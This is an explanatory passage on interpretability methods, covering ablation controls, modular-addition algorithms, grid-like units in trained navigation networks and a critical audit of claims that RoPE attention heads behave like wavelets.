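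An ablation can also miss something the network uses. If the output depends on the larger of two activations and both respond to the same edge, removing either one changes little. Removing both would reveal their effect. Testing a claim that the network uses several resolutions therefore means ablating the scales separately and in combination, since a fine-edge filter might partly compensate for a missing coarse-edge filter.

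Even when removing a pattern does large damage, the damage should be compared with that from removing something of equal size that lacks the pattern. Lin and colleagues made this comparison in DINOv3 by shrinking random directions as well as the ones that carried the position pattern.

### The same waves with a different algorithm

Even a successful ablation doesn't show how the network uses a pattern. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, also from 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of small transformers on modular addition. In both, the numbers lay on circles, as Nanda and colleagues' account predicts. The kind with ordinary attention behaved as if it multiplied sines and cosines. The other kind, which had its attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight, used a different method.

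That method starts from the average of the two numbers' positions on the circle. The average lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or exactly opposite, and doubling the direction gives the right answer in either case. (The name "pizza" comes from a line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza, on which both directions lie.) But the average gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart:

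cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2)

The sines follow the same rule, with sin((A + B)/2) at the end. On the 12-hour clock, three pairs with the same sum show what this does to the strength of the signal:

| pair | angle between the numbers | strength when multiplying | strength when averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 1 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 and 2 | 120° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 and 3 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

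If the network averages, its score for the right answer should depend on the distance between the two input numbers, but not if it multiplies. Zhong and colleagues found a strong dependence in the network with fixed attention and little in the one with ordinary attention. They also measured whether small changes to the two numbers affect the outputs in the same way, as they should when only the average matters. The similarity was about 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

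Telling these two methods apart required inputs on which they would behave differently, such as a pair of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Removing frequencies from the outputs could not have distinguished them, because both methods produce outputs made of the same waves.

Researchers extended the wave explanation to networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task and concluded that the networks instead sort permutations into families. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found structure that neither explanation included. For 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five items, they used their own explanation to prove mathematically that accuracy was at least 95%. The earlier explanations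 gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that multiplying and averaging are versions of one more general algorithm, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the results. The distinction that Zhong and colleagues measured still holds, because the two networks respond differently to distant numbers. Whether they count as having one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is.

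### Building the pattern in before training

If a pattern in trained weights is useful, a new network that starts with it might learn better. Trockman and Kolter tried this in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023). In pretrained vision transformers, they had noticed a bright diagonal in heatmaps of the query weights multiplied by the key weights. The product of the value and output weights often had a negative diagonal.

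If the query-key product is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the score between two patches is the dot product of their vectors, before the usual division by √d. For three patches with the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the first patch scores 1 with itself, 0.8 with the second and 0 with the third. Each patch therefore attends most to itself and to patches like it. Neighbouring patches have similar position embeddings, so this can favour nearby patches, much as a convolution does.

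Trockman and Kolter set the starting weights so that both products had approximately these diagonals, mixed with random noise, and then trained the networks normally. Accuracy improved by more than 5 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 4 on ImageNet over the usual random start. The diagonals are therefore a good starting point for training, but a trained network may not rely on them, because a helpful start can affect training and matter little afterwards. Showing that it does rely on them would require removing the diagonals from the trained weights.

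Such a benefit can fade with longer training, as it did with the structured random filters of Trockman and colleagues. When the filters could still learn, starting with the structure raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy from 75.99% to 77.11% after 50 passes through the data. After 150 passes, the two accuracies were 79.74% and 79.81%. In the smaller ConvNeXt-Atto, a structured start lowered accuracy by about 2 points after 50 passes. The structure seems to save training time in some networks, but a network that starts without it can catch up.

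This kind of test also needs a control. For the diagonal, one could start a second network with the same weight product but with its columns shuffled. Shuffling would keep the values, but a patch would no longer attend most to patches like itself. If the shuffled version helped just as much, the benefit would come from the size or spread of the starting weights, not from the diagonal.

A heatmap of a network trained this way will show a diagonal that was there before training began. The network may still use the diagonal, but only a change from the starting weights would be evidence of learning.

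## Grid cells in navigation networks: when the training target supplies the pattern

A network can also pick up a pattern from the answers that researchers train it to give. Several teams trained networks to keep track of their position in a room and found regular grids in the activations. The grids resembled the firing patterns of grid cells in animal brains, and researchers disagreed for years about whether the task or the form of the answers had produced them.

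### Grid cells in the brain

When a rat explores a room, a place cell in its hippocampus fires at one or a few spots. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a lattice of equilateral triangles. A heatmap of the grid cell's average firing rate across the floor shows a hexagonal pattern of blobs.

Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift, while each module has its own spacing. Dorrell and Whittington report in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2026) that a rodent has a handful of modules. Early experiments suggested that each spacing is 1.4 to 1.7 times the next smaller one, although it is unclear whether the ratio is constant. Grid cells therefore represent position at several resolutions, and they are the best-known biological code that does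 so.

A single lattice can't identify a place, since the same cells fire again one period further on, but several lattices with different periods together can. If a corridor has 12 places, one module of cells could repeat every 3 places and another every 4. Place 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4, and no other place in the corridor leaves both remainders. Seven cells, three in the first module and four in the second, are therefore enough to tell the 12 places apart.

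Grid cells probably help with path integration, which means working out one's position from one's own movements. For example, an animal that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can work out that it is 5 metres from where it started. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which disrupting the grid cells of mice impaired this ability.

### Three reports of grids in trained networks

A recurrent network processes its input step by step, combining each new input with its previous activations. In these studies the input was a simulated animal's movement, and the network had to report the animal's position. The three teams represented that position in different ways.

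Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks with 100 units to output x and y coordinates. They inspected the units' activation maps and sorted them into types, including grids, bands and responses to walls. The grids were roughly rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in hexagonal and triangular arenas. Grids appeared only when the researchers added noise to the network and penalised high activity. Cueva and Wei noted that their grids did not come in a variety of scales.

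In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, published the same year, Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each with a Gaussian bump of activity around its own location. The network had a layer of 512 units between its recurrent part and its output. The researchers applied dropout to this layer, silencing a random half of the units at each step.

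Banino and colleagues used a grid score to find grid-like units. The usual score starts from the autocorrelation of a unit's activity map, which shows how well the map matches itself after every possible shift. A program rotates the autocorrelation and measures how well it matches the unrotated version. The score is the lower of the matches at 60° and 120° minus the highest of those at 30°, 90° and 150°. If the matches are 0.7 and 0.8 at the first two angles and the highest of the other three is −0.1, the score is 0.7 − (−0.1) = 0.8. Hexagonal grids score highly because they look the same after every 60° turn.

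By this measure, 129 of the 512 units were more grid-like than maps with shuffled firing fields. Their spacings fitted three clusters, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before. Across 100 new training runs, an average of 23% of units were grid-like. Banino and colleagues concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", but also reported that the grids did not appear without dropout or similar regularisation.

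Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, compared these units with a different null, smoothed random noise. The units' grid scores were no higher than the noise's. Smoothed noise contains blobs of similar size, and some of them form a roughly hexagonal pattern by chance. The three clusters of spacings are therefore weak evidence for grids at three scales. The spacings passed a separate test for clustering, but that test doesn't measure whether the maps are grids.

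Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons by giving each place signal a negative ring around its positive centre and using ReLU to keep activations non-negative. They wrote that grids "arise in neural networks trained to path integrate under simple biologically plausible constraints".

### How the target selects one frequency

The negative ring matters because the network builds each place signal as a weighted sum of its hidden units' activations. The most useful hidden maps are therefore the ones that let it rebuild all the place signals accurately. Sorscher and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of the problem, these maps are the principal components of the place signals.

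The place signals all have the same shape and cover the room evenly, so the correlation between two places depends only on how far apart they are. The principal components are therefore waves, as with smooth noise. The variance along each wave is its power (squared strength) in a single place signal.

For a Gaussian bump of width σ, the strength of a wave is exp(−σ²k²/2), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. This is greatest at k = 0, which is a constant with no pattern. A centre with a surround is a narrow bump minus a wider one. If both bumps have the same total, the strength is

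exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2).

At k = 0 both terms are 1 and cancel. For very short waves both are close to 0. In between, the wide bump has already lost waves that the narrow one still contains, so the difference has a peak. With widths of 12 and 24 cm in an arena 2.2 metres across, the powers are:

| periods across the arena | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian bump | 1 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
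| centre minus surround | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The Gaussian target favours a constant pattern, and the target with a surround favours waves about 78 cm long. Doubling both widths would double the favoured wavelength.

This fixes the length of the waves but not their direction, and many mixtures of such waves rebuild the place signals equally well. The ban on negative activations favours a hexagonal grid, which is the sum of three waves with directions 60° apart and has high peaks and shallow troughs. Its lowest points are 1.22 standard deviations below its average, compared with 1.41 for a single wave and 2 for two waves at right angles, so it loses least when negative values are removed.

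Neither step involves movement or memory. Sorscher and colleagues also obtained hexagonal grids from a feedforward network that received place signals as input and did no path integration. The target and the ban on negative values were enough to produce the grids.

### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how much the grids depend on such choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate, using four recurrent architectures, four activation functions, three optimisers and five ways of encoding position. They also varied the loss, the dropout, the starting weights and the details of the place signals.

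A network passed the navigation test if its average position error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above a threshold of 0.8. Most networks passed the navigation test, but Schaeffer and colleagues found possible grids in fewer than 10% of those that did. The result depended heavily on the target:

| target | grids |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates, or distance and angle | none |
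| Gaussian place signals | none beyond smoothed noise |
| centre minus surround, bumps of equal height | none |
| centre minus surround, heights chosen to favour one wavelength | very rare |
| difference of softmaxes with a well-chosen width | yes, at one spacing |
| difference of softmaxes with varied place signals | none |

The code behind Sorscher and colleagues' work used the "difference of softmaxes" as its target, but their papers described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights. Softmax makes each set of bumps add up to 1 across all the place cells, so their difference adds up to 0 and the constant disappears. With equal heights, a bump twice as wide has four times the total in two dimensions, so the constant dominates again, and someone who followed the papers' description would have found no grids.

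A favourable power spectrum doesn't guarantee grid cells either. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 1,086 networks with surrounds in the range where the theory predicts grids, and only one matched the results of the softmax target. Two more runs with that network's settings but different random starts failed to match them. The theory describes the best solution to a simplified problem, and training a recurrent network doesn't always reach that solution.

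The varied place signals were meant to be more realistic, since real place cells often have several firing fields of different sizes. Each simulated cell had four fields on average, and widths ranged from 6 cm to 1 metre. The networks still tracked their position accurately, but the grids disappeared. This experiment changed the number of fields and their widths together, and the range of widths was large, so it doesn't show how much variation is needed to remove the grids.

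The sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that training on coordinates doesn't normally produce hexagonal grids, but it doesn't rule out that Cueva and Wei's training method produces grids. The settings they list include dropout and a penalty on large weights, but not the penalty on high activity that Cueva and Wei found essential. Their score also measures how hexagonal a pattern is, while many of Cueva and Wei's grids were rectangular.

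No target produced the several distinct scales found in the brain. In almost every run with the softmax target, the spacings formed a single cluster, and a wider place signal gave a wider grid. Schaeffer and colleagues then pooled networks trained with place signals of different widths to imitate a set of modules. The ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the 1.4 seen in animals. A figure combining these networks would show grids at many scales, but the researchers would have set each scale by choosing the width of the place signal.

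The 10% figure depends on how many runs the researchers devoted to each setting, so it isn't the probability that path integration produces grids. Suppose one target produces grids in half of its runs and the others never do. With 1,000 runs on that target and 9,000 on the others, 5% of the networks have grids. Another 1,000 runs on the successful target would raise the share to 9%, even though each target's rate is unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, so their overall figure is probably biased towards grids. Comparing the rates for different targets is more informative than looking at the total.

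### Where the two sides differ

Sorscher and five co-authors replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered them in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). According to this second paper, Sorscher and co-authors argued that the existing theory already explained the failures, that Gaussian targets can produce grids with suitable settings, and that the softmax target works over a range of widths.

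The reply came with new code that did produce lattices from Gaussian targets, though square ones, using a more complex network with 50% dropout. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate or optimiser, the lattices disappeared, but the network could still path integrate well. They also went back to the simpler network and tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm, but found nothing more grid-like than smoothed noise. Gaussian targets can therefore lead to lattices, but only with training choices that the navigation task doesn't require.

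The dispute about widths is harder to judge. Schaeffer and colleagues had reported that a width of 12 cm worked well but 11 and 13 cm did not. The reply showed grids throughout the range from 11 to 13 cm, but in networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024. Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated their sweep from 8 to 20 cm with 4,096 units and again found that the grids depended strongly on the width. The two results for large networks may be compatible, because grids could be stable between 11 and 13 cm and still disappear at 8 or 20 cm.

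The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 paper itself describes nonnegative activity and place signals with a surround as essential. The sides mostly disagree about whether these are modest biological assumptions or a way of building in the grid pattern. Dorrell and Whittington regard the sensitivity to settings as a minor objection, since the brain could use the settings that work. They take the objection to the surround more seriously, because a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better. Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger case on the narrower question of what caused the grid patterns in the heatmaps, because thousands of networks solved the same task without forming grids.

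Path integration does affect the grids' orientation, however. According to Dorrell and Whittington, models that only encode position produce grids in two orientations, 30° apart, and adding path integration gives all the grids the same orientation, as in a real module. In these models, the target sets the spacing, the ban on negative values favours hexagons, and the path-integration task aligns the grids, so a claim that "the task produced the grid" combines three features with different causes.

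A network may also use a pattern that its training target supplied. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units, navigation became much worse, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect. But Dorrell and Whittington cite two other studies of similar networks in which units with striped maps did the path integration and the network didn't need its grid units. So the role of the grids seems to vary between networks, and knowing that the target shaped them doesn't establish whether a particular network needs them.

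As a further argument, Sorscher and colleagues reported that their networks' activation maps predict recordings from rats almost as well as another rat's neurons do. Their own control weakens this argument, because random maps generated with the same averages and correlations as the recordings predicted the recordings about equally well. A good match to brain data therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the brain's grid code.

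### Several scales without a position target

More recent models drop the place signals and reward the network directly for giving different places different activations. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, one by Dorrell and others and one by Schaeffer, Khona and others, both published in 2023. Both penalise each pair of places by

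exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between their activation vectors and σ sets how far apart counts as distinct. If two places are 1σ apart, the penalty is 0.61, and moving them to 2σ saves 0.47. If they are already 3σ apart, the penalty is only 0.01, so there is almost nothing left to gain. Training therefore concentrates on places that the network still confuses. A single lattice gives places one period apart identical activations, with the maximum penalty of 1, and a second lattice with a different spacing can separate them.

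Earlier objectives lack this levelling off. They continue to reward the network for pushing apart places that are already easy to distinguish, so a second scale brings little benefit. Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes for a small number of neurons:

| reward for separating places | without path integration | with path integration |
|---|---|---|
| keeps growing | place cells | one grid module |
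| levels off | place cells with several fields | several grid modules |

When there were more neurons than places to distinguish, ordinary place cells were best in every case. The need for several scales therefore comes from the task, the objective and a shortage of neurons together. This is stronger evidence about how a multi-resolution code arises than grids in networks trained on place signals can provide, because nobody specified a set of scales in advance.

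A length chosen by the researchers can still enter through the training objective. The 2023 network by Schaeffer, Khona and others had no position target, but its objective included a term that keeps distances between activations proportional to distances between the corresponding places when those places are close together. Dorrell and Whittington show that in another model a term of this kind favours one frequency, which depends on a length the researchers set. Changing that length would show which properties of the modules depend on it.

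The network's design may also produce the pattern. In *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025), hexagonal maps appear in a path-integrating network that encodes its starting position on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that wraps around in two directions. Some of the repetition may come from that surface. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trains a single network to predict what it will sense next from its movements and distorted earlier observations. Grid cells and place cells both develop in its hidden layers, so the place cells are a result of training rather than its target.

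Dorrell and Whittington conclude that, given the limits on real neurons, grid cells are an efficient code for position that also makes path integration easy. Their conclusion relies partly on their own models, but it fits the earlier large sweeps, in which path integration alone was never enough to produce grid cells. No model yet explains all the main facts, including the cells that fire in a grid pattern but also depend on the direction of travel.

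### Varying the encoding and reporting the failures

The easiest check is to compute the power spectrum of the target before training. If it peaks at the same wavelength as the hidden units' maps, the target may have supplied the pattern. Training with place signals of two or three widths then shows whether the grid spacing changes with the width. Another useful check is to train a network on the same target without the navigation task, as Sorscher and colleagues did with their feedforward network.

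A test that changes the training target also needs to change the input encoding. Banino and colleagues used the place signals to set their network's starting state as well as its target, so changing only the target would have left a place code in the input. Transformers have a similar problem when their positional encodings contain waves.

For a sweep to count as evidence, researchers should report the number of runs for each setting, how many solved the task and how many showed the pattern, including the settings where none did. Researchers often use three random starts per setting, which is too few to establish that a pattern is absent. A pattern that appears in 60% of runs would be absent from all three about 6% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 6% with 95% confidence takes about 50 runs, with none showing the pattern.

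## Auditing a claim that attention heads behave like wavelets

*Beyond Position* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) argues that attention heads in language models with RoPE learn to act like a wavelet transform, a multi-resolution code in which some heads handle fine detail and others broad context. Its tables are detailed enough for readers to check most of the argument.

### The claim and its measures

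In RoPE, a fast rotation separates neighbouring tokens clearly but soon repeats, so some distant positions look alike. A slow rotation takes longer to repeat but barely separates neighbours. Ruscio and colleagues argue that models overcome this trade-off by using different heads for different scales, much as a wavelet transform splits a signal into coarse and fine levels. They add that this behaviour is distinctive of RoPE, develops in phases during training, and obeys the uncertainty principle, a mathematical limit on how precisely a signal can be localised in both position and frequency.

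The trade-off is milder than claimed, because each head uses dozens of frequencies at once. If the rotation of one pair of dimensions repeats every 1,000 tokens, that pair can't distinguish position 1 from position 1,001, but the other pairs can. Grid cell modules with different spacings identify places in the same way. RoPE therefore doesn't force heads to specialise, though they still may.

The study used 500 passages from Wikipedia. For each head, it represents attention as a list of shares a(t) over the token positions t, without specifying how the head's full grid of shares becomes a single list. It then computes these measures:

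- **Band power** is the share of the list's power spectrum at low, middle and high frequencies. The bands meet at wavelengths of 8 and 2.67 tokens.
- **Frequency selectivity** is the power at the strongest frequency divided by the power at all the others.
- **Positional entropy**, −Σ a(t) ln a(t), is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. **Spectral entropy** applies the same formula to each frequency's share of the power. The correlation between the two is ρ.
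- **Scale sensitivity** compares a text with a version that keeps only half or a quarter of its tokens. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the wavelet coefficients of the two attention lists, so 0 means no change.
- **Reconstruction error** is the relative difference between a list and the result of transforming it into wavelet coefficients and back.

These are the main results:

| model | selectivity | spectral entropy | scale sensitivity, half | scale sensitivity, quarter | ρ |
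|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.700 | 2.492 | 0.058 | 0.100 | −0.438 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 2.370 | 0.038 | 0.089 | −0.510 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.794 | 2.244 | 0.038 | 0.090 | −0.526 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.174 | 3.786 | 0.082 | 0.121 | −0.737 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.804 | 2.443 | 0.030 | 0.074 | −0.421 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.691 | 2.495 | 0.038 | 0.090 | −0.474 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.552 | 2.783 | 0.059 | 0.099 | −0.490 |

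Ruscio and colleagues interpret the low scale sensitivity as a sign that the heads work the same way at different text lengths, and the negative ρ as a sign that the models have learned to satisfy the uncertainty principle. An audit can check whether a network without wavelet-like behaviour could have produced a different result on each measure.

### Reconstruction error is near zero for any list

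A wavelet transform is invertible, so converting any list of numbers into coefficients and back returns the original list with zero error, even if the numbers are dice rolls. The reconstruction errors for the seven models lie between 1.16 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.41 × 10⁻⁷, about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

Ruscio and colleagues rebuild the heads' attention patterns from a standard wavelet with low error. In one place they use the low error as a check that their software is numerically stable, which is reasonable. Elsewhere they treat it as evidence that attention has a wavelet structure, but that would require the opposite test, rebuilding other signals from the heads' attention patterns.

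An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Position* (Ruscio and Silvestri, 2024), relied on this measure even more. It reported errors between 0.014 and 0.031 that tended to be smaller in larger models, and called this "perhaps the strongest evidence" for wavelet-like behaviour. In the 2025 version, the error rises with size across the Pythia models, from 0.00003 to 0.00009, which the paper attributes to more complex attention patterns in larger models. Two of the 2025 tables give errors for Pythia 12B that differ by a factor of about 700.

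### Focused attention has a broad spectrum

The negative correlation between the two entropies also arises without learning. If a head can attend to 64 positions, its spectrum has 33 frequencies, from the constant to the fastest alternation. Without any window, the entropies are:

| attention | positional entropy | spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|
| equal over all 64 tokens | ln 64 = 4.16 | 0 |
| equal over 8 neighbouring tokens | ln 8 = 2.08 | 2.15 |
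| all on one token | 0 | ln 33 = 3.50 |

A constant list contains only the zero frequency, while a single spike contains every frequency equally. A head that is more focused in some texts than in others therefore tends to have a negative ρ. Ruscio and colleagues applied a Hann window, which fades a list to zero at both ends. This raises the spectral entropy of uniform attention from 0 to 0.50 but doesn't change the direction of the effect.

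A positive ρ is possible, for example if a head switches between regular and irregular patterns. But the uncertainty principle holds for every signal, so the fact that a network's heads satisfy it is no evidence of learning. The paper's comparison models, which don't use RoPE, also have negative correlations, from −0.606 to −0.790. The paper doesn't report ρ for an untrained network.

In the 2024 version, ρ was positive for all seven models. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.657 in 2024 and −0.421 in 2025. Ruscio and Silvestri interpreted the higher positive values as increasingly integrated wavelet-like processing, and the 2025 paper calls the negative values "a powerful confirmation" of the uncertainty principle. The 2025 appendix mentions corrected data but doesn't explain the correction. ρ can't test the claim if positive and negative values both count as support.

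### Low frequencies are not necessarily broad context

In Pythia 12B, the low band contains 60 to 80% of the power, the middle band 15 to 25% and the high band 5 to 15%. Ruscio and colleagues compare this split to the levels of language, linking the high band to local grammar, the middle band to relationships within a sentence, and the low band to topics and the structure of whole documents.

The low band contains every wavelength longer than 8 tokens, so power in that band could reflect patterns the length of a clause or of a document. Very local attention can also have most of its power there. Suppose a head's attention falls by a third with each token back, so that its average attention distance is only two tokens. In a long text, its low, middle and high bands contain about 71%, 23% and 5% of the power. These shares are all within the reported ranges, even though the head has one short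 scale rather than a hierarchy of scales.

Attention shares are never negative, so before windowing, no frequency can have more power than the zero frequency. Subtracting the average first would remove this peak, but the paper doesn't mention doing so. Without that step, selectivity mostly measures how evenly a head spreads its attention, so a high value doesn't mean the head is tuned to a particular scale.

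Selectivity also depends on how many zeros the software adds to the end of the list before computing the spectrum. Padding samples the same spectrum at more closely spaced frequencies, so the peak keeps its height but more of the surrounding power counts as "other frequencies". With a Hann window, uniform attention has a selectivity of 4 without padding and 1 when zeros double the length of the list. The paper mentions zero padding but doesn't give the amount.

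The models' selectivities changed greatly between the two versions of the paper. In 2024 they ranged from 6.5 to 10.0, and Mistral had the second lowest. In 2025 they ranged from 0.17 to 0.80, and Mistral had the highest. Pythia 2.8B was in the middle of the range in 2024 but by far the lowest in 2025, when Ruscio and colleagues suggested that models of this size go through a "transitional exploration phase". The later version used different texts as well as a different calculation, so either could have contributed to the changes. Because Pythia 2.8B's unusually low selectivity appears under only one version of the calculation, it is weak evidence of a developmental phase.

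### A wavelet would not have low scale sensitivity

Scale sensitivity is more informative because it can be high or low, but a wavelet would produce a high value rather than a low one. For example, the pattern 1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 is a Haar wavelet four places wide, with one nonzero coefficient at the middle level of detail. Squeezed to half its width, it becomes 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and its one nonzero coefficient is at the finest level. The two sets of coefficients are nonzero in different positions, so their cosine similarity is 0 and the scale sensitivity is 1. Shrinking a pattern moves its wavelet coefficients to another level, and this measure counts the move as a change.

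Scale sensitivity doesn't depend much on wavelets. The study used an orthogonal wavelet (Daubechies-2), and orthogonal transforms preserve the angles between lists, so two full sets of coefficients have the same cosine similarity as the original attention lists, apart from effects at the ends. The measure therefore shows whether attention falls in similar places after the text is shortened. The paper doesn't specify the rule for choosing which tokens to keep or the method for aligning lists of different lengths, and both could affect the result.

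Ruscio and colleagues also report that the sensitivity roughly doubles when the text shrinks from half its length to a quarter, and suggest that this follows a power law. Two points can't establish a power law, and a larger cut should change attention more in almost any network. They describe the increase as consistent across all the Pythia models, but their table shows small decreases for the three smallest, such as from 0.162 to 0.159 for Pythia 160M.

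### What changes during training

Measurements from saved checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B provide the most useful control in the study:

| training step | selectivity | spectral entropy | low-frequency power | scale sensitivity, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.757 | 2.277 | 77.0% | 0.523 |
| 512 | 0.369 | 3.169 | 54.4% | 0.533 |
| 1,000 | 0.230 | 3.522 | 43.4% | 0.617 |
| 5,000 | 0.294 | 3.381 | 48.6% | 0.742 |
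| 143,000 | 0.454 | 3.010 | 59.7% | 0.740 |

Low frequencies dominate even without training. The untrained network has 77% of its power at low frequencies, within the 60 to 80% range that Ruscio and colleagues offer as evidence of learned structure in Pythia 12B, and training reduces this share to 59.7%. Selectivity before training is 0.757, higher than in most of the trained models in the main table.

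Scale sensitivity rises during training, so by this measure training makes the heads less stable when the text gets shorter. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the trained model's strategies as more brittle, but in their conclusion they still present scale invariance as something RoPE models achieve.

The final value is also hard to reconcile with the table that compares Pythia models of different sizes. Pythia 6.9B has a scale sensitivity of 0.740 at the end of training in this table, but 0.062 in that one. A different way of shortening the texts might explain the gap, but the paper doesn't mention one. A value of 0.740 would make this RoPE model more sensitive than both models that the paper describes as rigid, BERT (0.507) and T5 (0.627).

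Training clearly changes the spectra. Selectivity reaches its minimum and spectral entropy peaks around step 1,000, which Ruscio and colleagues call an exploratory phase. Li (2026) offers another possible cause in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*. In Pythia 160M and 410M, previous-token attention rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and heads that find and continue repeated sequences appeared in the same period.

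A head that puts all its attention on one token has a flat spectrum, with about 25% of its power at low frequencies. Its spectral entropy is at the maximum, and its selectivity over 64 positions is 1/32, or 0.03. If many heads learn to pick out single tokens around step 1,000, the averages will move as the table shows. Li's scores are for individual heads in smaller models, so they don't prove that this happened across Pythia 6.9B. Measuring how focused each head is at these checkpoints would test whether it did.

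Ruscio and colleagues suggest starting new models with wavelet-like heads to skip the exploratory phase of training. If that phase is when heads learn to find the previous token and to continue repeated text, a model that skipped it would need to start with those abilities, and wavelet-like heads might not provide them.

### The comparison between encodings

To show that the behaviour is distinctive of RoPE, Ruscio and colleagues compare Llama 3.2 3B with three other models. They call this an ablation study, although they don't remove anything from a model. The table adds Pythia 160M from another part of their paper:

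| model | position encoding | can tokens attend to later ones? | approximate size | scale sensitivity, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | RoPE | no | 3 billion | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 | learned, absolute | no | 124 million | 0.141 |
| Pythia 160M | RoPE | no | 160 million | 0.162 |
| BERT | learned, absolute | yes | 110 million | 0.507 |
| Flan-T5 | learned, relative | yes, in its encoder | 250 million | 0.627 |

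The paper lists GPT-2 as having no positional encoding, but GPT-2 learns a vector for every position. Luo and Love group GPT-2 with BERT for this reason. The paper therefore has no control model that lacks positional encoding, and its conclusions about how models behave "in the absence of positional guidance" don't follow from the GPT-2 results.

With the label corrected, the comparison suggests that the causal mask explains the results better than the type of encoding does. GPT-2 and BERT have the same type of encoding and are about the same size, but BERT's scale sensitivity is 3.6 times as high. One major difference is that GPT-2 has a causal mask and BERT doesn't. Across the whole table, the models with a causal mask have low values and the two that can attend to later tokens have high ones. However, the models also differ in other ways, such as BERT having learned to fill in hidden words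 while GPT-2 learned to predict the next one.

Size matters too. Llama has more than 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and among the Pythia models, scale sensitivity falls from about 0.15 in the smallest to about 0.06 in the largest. Pythia 160M is a much closer match for GPT-2, as both have 12 heads per layer:

| measure | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| frequency selectivity | 0.514 | 0.500 |
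| spectral entropy | 2.868 | 3.018 |
| scale sensitivity, half | 0.141 | 0.162 |
| scale sensitivity, quarter | 0.152 | 0.159 |
| ρ | −0.672 | −0.722 |

The RoPE model is slightly more sensitive to scale than the model without RoPE, and the other measures are similar. The comparison covers only one pair of models, trained on different texts, and Pythia applies RoPE to only a quarter of each head's coordinates. Still, the advantage the paper attributes to RoPE disappears in this comparison, which is the fairest one available in its data.

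### Attention sinks could produce the same scores

The same three researchers, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, studied attention sinks in *What are you sinking?* (2025). They report that the first token typically receives 30 to 40% of the attention in models with standard RoPE. Models like BERT use both the first and the last token as anchors.

A sink at the first token could produce a low scale sensitivity without any wavelet-like behaviour. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 60 others, so each of those gets 1%. After shortening the text, it again gives 40% to the first token, but the rest goes to 60 completely different positions. The cosine similarity between the two lists is

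0.4² / (0.4² + 60 × 0.01²) = 0.16/0.166 = 0.964,

so the scale sensitivity is 0.036. With 30% on the first token, it is 0.083. The seven models in the main table range from 0.030 to 0.082.

If the study aligns the lists at the start, a model with equal anchors at both ends would have a scale sensitivity of around 0.5, because the first anchor stays in place but the last one moves when the text gets shorter. BERT's value is 0.507. These calculations depend on simple assumptions about the heads and the alignment, so the close agreement could be a coincidence.

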